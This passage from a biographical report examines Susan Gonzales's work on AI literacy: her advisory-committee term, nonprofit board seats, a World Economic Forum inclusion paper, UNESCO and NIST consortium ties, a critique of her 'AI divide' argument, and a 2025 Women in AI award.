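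The resemblance does not show that Gonzales or the committee influenced the policy. Organisations such as aiEDU and TeachAI, which the drafters consulted, were also promoting AI in schools, and Trump had already made workforce training part of his AI policy in 2019. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) pairs the committee's earlier recommendations with matching parts of Biden's order, such as the appointment of a chief AI officer in each agency, but these matches show only agreement, not who persuaded whom. The literacy paper could not have shaped that order because it came out afterwards.

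### The end of her term

Gonzales's term was due to end in April 2025, the month Trump issued his education order. There is no known record of a second term, though the rules allowed one. The dates come from a web page archived in January 2025, so they do not confirm that she served the full term.

It is unclear what happened to the committee after that. Four members appointed in September 2024 had terms running to September 2027, but the terms of the remaining original members were all due to expire with hers. Without reappointments or replacements, the committee would have fallen below the nine members that NAIAC gave as its legal minimum. Federal advisory bodies normally lapse unless they are renewed, but Congress had exempted this one, so it could continue to exist in law even if it stopped meeting.

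## What other posts has she held, and what is she working on now?

Gonzales has sat on the boards of the Eva Longoria Foundation and EqualAI, and has worked with the World Economic Forum on a paper about inclusive AI. One biography also lists a role for her at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Her recent work outside AIandYou's programmes is mostly talks and interviews about the AI divide.

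Some of these posts are much easier to confirm than others:

| Post | When | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva Longoria Foundation, board | 2022 to at least 2024 | Tax filing | Unknown after 2024 |
| Sandberg family foundation and LeanIn.Org, board | 2022 to 2024 | Speaker biographies only | Unclear |
| EqualAI, board | By 2024 | EqualAI's own website | Still listed in a 2025 biography |
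| World Economic Forum, Global Future Council | 2022 | Forum press release | Probably ended |
| World Economic Forum, Global AI Action Alliance | About 2022 | Speaker biography only | Probably ended |
| NIST AI safety consortium | From February 2024 | NIST member list | AIandYou no longer listed in October 2026 |
| UNESCO Women for Ethical AI | 2025 | Speaker biography only | Described there as current |

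### The boards

The actress Eva Longoria started the Eva Longoria Foundation, which gives money to Latino causes. ProPublica's *Eva Longoria Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings, lists Gonzales as an unpaid board member. Grantable's *The Eva Longoria Foundation* dates the filing to 2024 and lists her time as one hour, presumably per week. The other board member was Henry Munoz, probably the Henry R. Muñoz III who chaired the Latino museum commission when she was a vice chair.

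This small charity took in about $90,000 in 2023 and spent about $2 million, which left it with less than $59,000. A year later it had about $451,000. One of its grants was $250,000 for Latino Prosperity, a California group that works on economic policy.

Gonzales's biographies are the only evidence so far that she has held a board seat at Sheryl Sandberg's foundation. LULAC listed her in 2022 as a board member of both "the Sheryl Sandberg/Dave Goldberg Foundation" and Lean In, and its 2024 biography also listed them separately. But Lean In treats LeanIn.Org and the Sandberg Goldberg Bernthal Family Foundation as one nonprofit, so the two seats may be one. Gonzales is not among the directors ProPublica shows for what appears to be 2021, or on the later list on Grantable. She may have served between the two filings or sat on an advisory board.

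Her seat on EqualAI's board is better documented. EqualAI's *Leadership*, an undated page from after July 2022, lists her as one of seven board members, along with Miriam Vogel and Reggie Townsend, her colleagues on NAIAC. Conferences for Women's 2025 biography of her mentions no other board. She may have left the others by then, or someone may just have shortened the text.

### The World Economic Forum paper

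In 2022, Gonzales helped to produce the World Economic Forum paper *A Blueprint for Equity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*. Three of her biographies give the wrong title. LULAC and Conferences for Women call it "A Pathway to Equity and Inclusion in AI", and PowerToFly calls it "A Blueprint for Equitable and Inclusive AI". PowerToFly's version may come from the press release, which has a similar headline.

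The World Economic Forum (2022) released the paper on 29 June. Its Global Future Council on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity, a group of outside experts, had worked on it for ten months, meeting monthly, conducting anonymous interviews and holding a workshop with members of the Forum's Global AI Action Alliance. Brookings describes Gonzales as an adviser to both bodies, but her later biographies mention only the paper.

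In the press release, Gonzales said "we created a roadmap with actionable items", so she counted herself among its creators. "Co-author" is a fair description if it means one contributor to a group paper, though how much she contributed is unknown.

The council argued that developers should consider equity and inclusion at every stage of building an AI system, and that organisations should do the same across the companies and public bodies around it. Systems built without considering equity and inclusion can harm ethnic, cultural, linguistic and other minorities, and can lose businesses money or damage their reputations. The paper was for managers, technical teams and decision-makers in companies and government.

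*Prioritise equitable hiring practices & career-building opportunities*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends hiring people from outside the usual AI careers and making this part of workforce planning. A more varied team may notice problems that a narrower one would miss. It will still need good data and enough authority to delay a product that doesn't work for everyone.

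Gonzales made much the same case for diverse teams in her NAIAC statement a year later. The blueprint makes recommendations to people who build AI, whereas most of her work, through AIandYou, teaches people who use it.

### UNESCO

According to PowerToFly, Gonzales sits on the advisory team of UNESCO's Women for Ethical AI and co-authored a 2024 UNESCO publication, "AI literacy and the new Digital Divide - A Global Call for Action". No other source has turned up for either claim.

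Two sources confirm that the group itself exists. Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson joins UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI expert platform* describes it as 17 women from universities, civil society, companies and regulators who help governments and businesses include women equally in designing and using AI. They also promote fairer algorithms and data, and encourage girls and women to enter the field. *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists the group as a UNESCO project.

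Gonzales's involvement in the UNESCO publication is plausible because its title closely fits her usual subject. But PowerToFly's biography gets the Forum paper's title slightly wrong and misdates the NAIAC paper by a year, so its details about the UNESCO publication also need checking. The biography doesn't include the month of publication or any co-authors.

### The NIST consortium

In February 2024 NIST, the federal standards agency, listed AIandYou among the first members of its AI safety consortium, alongside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (NIST, 2024). LULAC reported that year that Gonzales had been "appointed" to the consortium, which makes it sound like her seat on NAIAC, but the consortium's members were organisations that had applied to join.

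The consortium's purpose was to develop ways to test whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. NIST (2023) invited any organisation with relevant expertise, products, data or models to send a letter of interest. Members would sign a cooperative research agreement. NIST expected them to contribute expertise in fields such as AI measurement or how people and AI work together, as well as models and data, support for shared projects, or space for researchers and workshops.

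A small education charity could most easily have offered knowledge of how the public understands AI. What AIandYou actually contributed is unknown.

In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes but did not have to reapply. AIandYou is not among the members that NIST listed on 20 October 2026. It may have declined to sign, missed the request or left earlier.

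Like AIandYou, EqualAI and the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS were on NIST's first list but are no longer listed. Some groups with a social or educational purpose remain, including Queer in AI and the New York Public Library.

### The AI divide argument

Gonzales made her case in *AI Literacy Series Ep. 6* (Vogel, 2025), an interview of about 51 minutes published on EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?* on 7 April 2025. She was a friendly guest for Vogel and her co-host, Rosalind Wiseman, because she was on EqualAI's board and had served on the committee Vogel chaired. The episode summary covers fear of AI, basic knowledge, jobs and small businesses, and the need to act before a "window" closes.

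Together with what she has said elsewhere, the argument runs like this:

1. People who do not understand a technology, or are afraid of it, tend not to adopt it.
2. AI now affects jobs and small businesses, so people who do not adopt it miss opportunities.
3. Groups that learn about AI late will therefore fall behind, and there is little time to prevent this.

The first step is too strong, because people use a lot of AI without understanding it, as in Gonzales's own bakery comparison. The blind Facebook users who first interested her in AI could benefit from it without taking a course. The claim works better for tools people have to seek out, such as the marketing software in her small business example.

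The Pew survey that her committee cited in 2023 doesn't show whether poor understanding keeps people from using AI. It measured awareness, and someone who cannot identify the AI in an app may still use the app every day. A survey would have to measure both understanding and use in the same people, and account for differences in income, age and occupation.

The claim that AI affects work is easier to accept, but learning about AI will not necessarily protect the people whose jobs it threatens. A translator can become very good with AI tools and still lose clients who decide to use the tools themselves. The small business owner is in a better position, because the business keeps any time or money the tool saves.

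Whether late learners fall behind depends on how long an early start remains useful. Some of what people learned about chatbots in 2023 was how to work around faults that later versions no longer had, so beginners can now skip it. But a worker whose job is changing this year cannot wait for the tools to get easier. The "window" is the weakest part of the argument because EqualAI's summary gives no date for it, so the warning is hard to test and could be repeated every year.

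In *AI divide*, a blog post for the UN children's agency UNICEF, Hanan argues that when people adopt AI faster than societies include everyone, it does more than expose existing inequalities. This supports Gonzales's concern about groups being left out, but it does not show that a lack of understanding is the main cause.

Sometimes the cause is the technology. *Closing the Digital Divide in AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, points out that people gain little from language tools that don't work in the language they speak. A medical tool that works only in English could widen gaps in health care. A patient who speaks another language might understand what the tool does and still be unable to use it. AIandYou's Spanish videos can explain AI to people who don't read English, but they can't make someone else's product work in another language.

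### Users or developers?

This points to a general problem with literacy programmes, which ask the public to adapt to systems that other people designed. If a company's hiring software wrongly rejects qualified applicants, the applicants cannot fix it by learning how it works.

Another guest in the same podcast series was danah boyd of Microsoft Research. According to EqualAI's summary, boyd wants people to ask who is designing AI systems, what the systems' limits are and what kind of future they are building. Those questions can also be part of AI literacy, but they lead more directly to developers' choices than a lesson on using ChatGPT does.

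Gonzales has put some of the responsibility on people other than users. The Forum blueprint was addressed to developers and managers, and she has complained about the lack of rules on deepfakes. The description of her PowerToFly talk also gives policymakers and organisations a part in closing the gap. These are not direct replies to the objection, but they show how she might answer it.

A better argument for literacy than the one about adoption is that people who know software may have screened their job application can ask for an explanation or file a complaint. Speakers at NAIAC's 2023 briefings asked for this kind of help. Such requests and complaints work only if the company has to answer, so rules are needed as well as education.

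### Talks, legislators and an award

In 2025 Gonzales spoke on a panel about practical, everyday uses of AI at a California event run by Conferences for Women. Her PowerToFly talk probably took place in the second half of that year. The event page is undated, but it refers to being "AI literate in 2025" and her biography there mentions an award she won in June. She has no known public appearance with a firm date in 2026.

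PowerToFly also reports that Gonzales works directly with members of the US Senate and House and with California legislators, encouraging them to promote AI literacy in their communities. The biography names no legislators, bills or meetings, and it does not say she drafts or lobbies for laws. The only identifiable contact is Ted Lieu, the California congressman who attended AIandYou's town hall.

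The same biography describes her as an AI literacy adviser to the Biden White House and "the Transition Team" through NAIAC. The mention of the transition team probably refers to the advice the committee prepared for the incoming Trump administration. No known record shows that she held a separate post on the transition.

On 1 April 2025, AIandYou announced that Gonzales was a finalist for AI for Social Impact Leader of the Year (*Susan Gonzales Selected as Women in AI North America Finalist*, 2025). Women in AI, an international network, held the award ceremony in Toronto on 6 June, and *Women Leading AI* (Clement, Raj and Sala, 2025) lists her among the winners. A later biography calls her the winner, but she shared the title with four other people.

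The organisers chose 170 finalists from a little over 250 nominations, so being a finalist was not especially rare. A jury of 55 experts helped to pick 54 winners across 12 categories, or roughly one for every five nominations.
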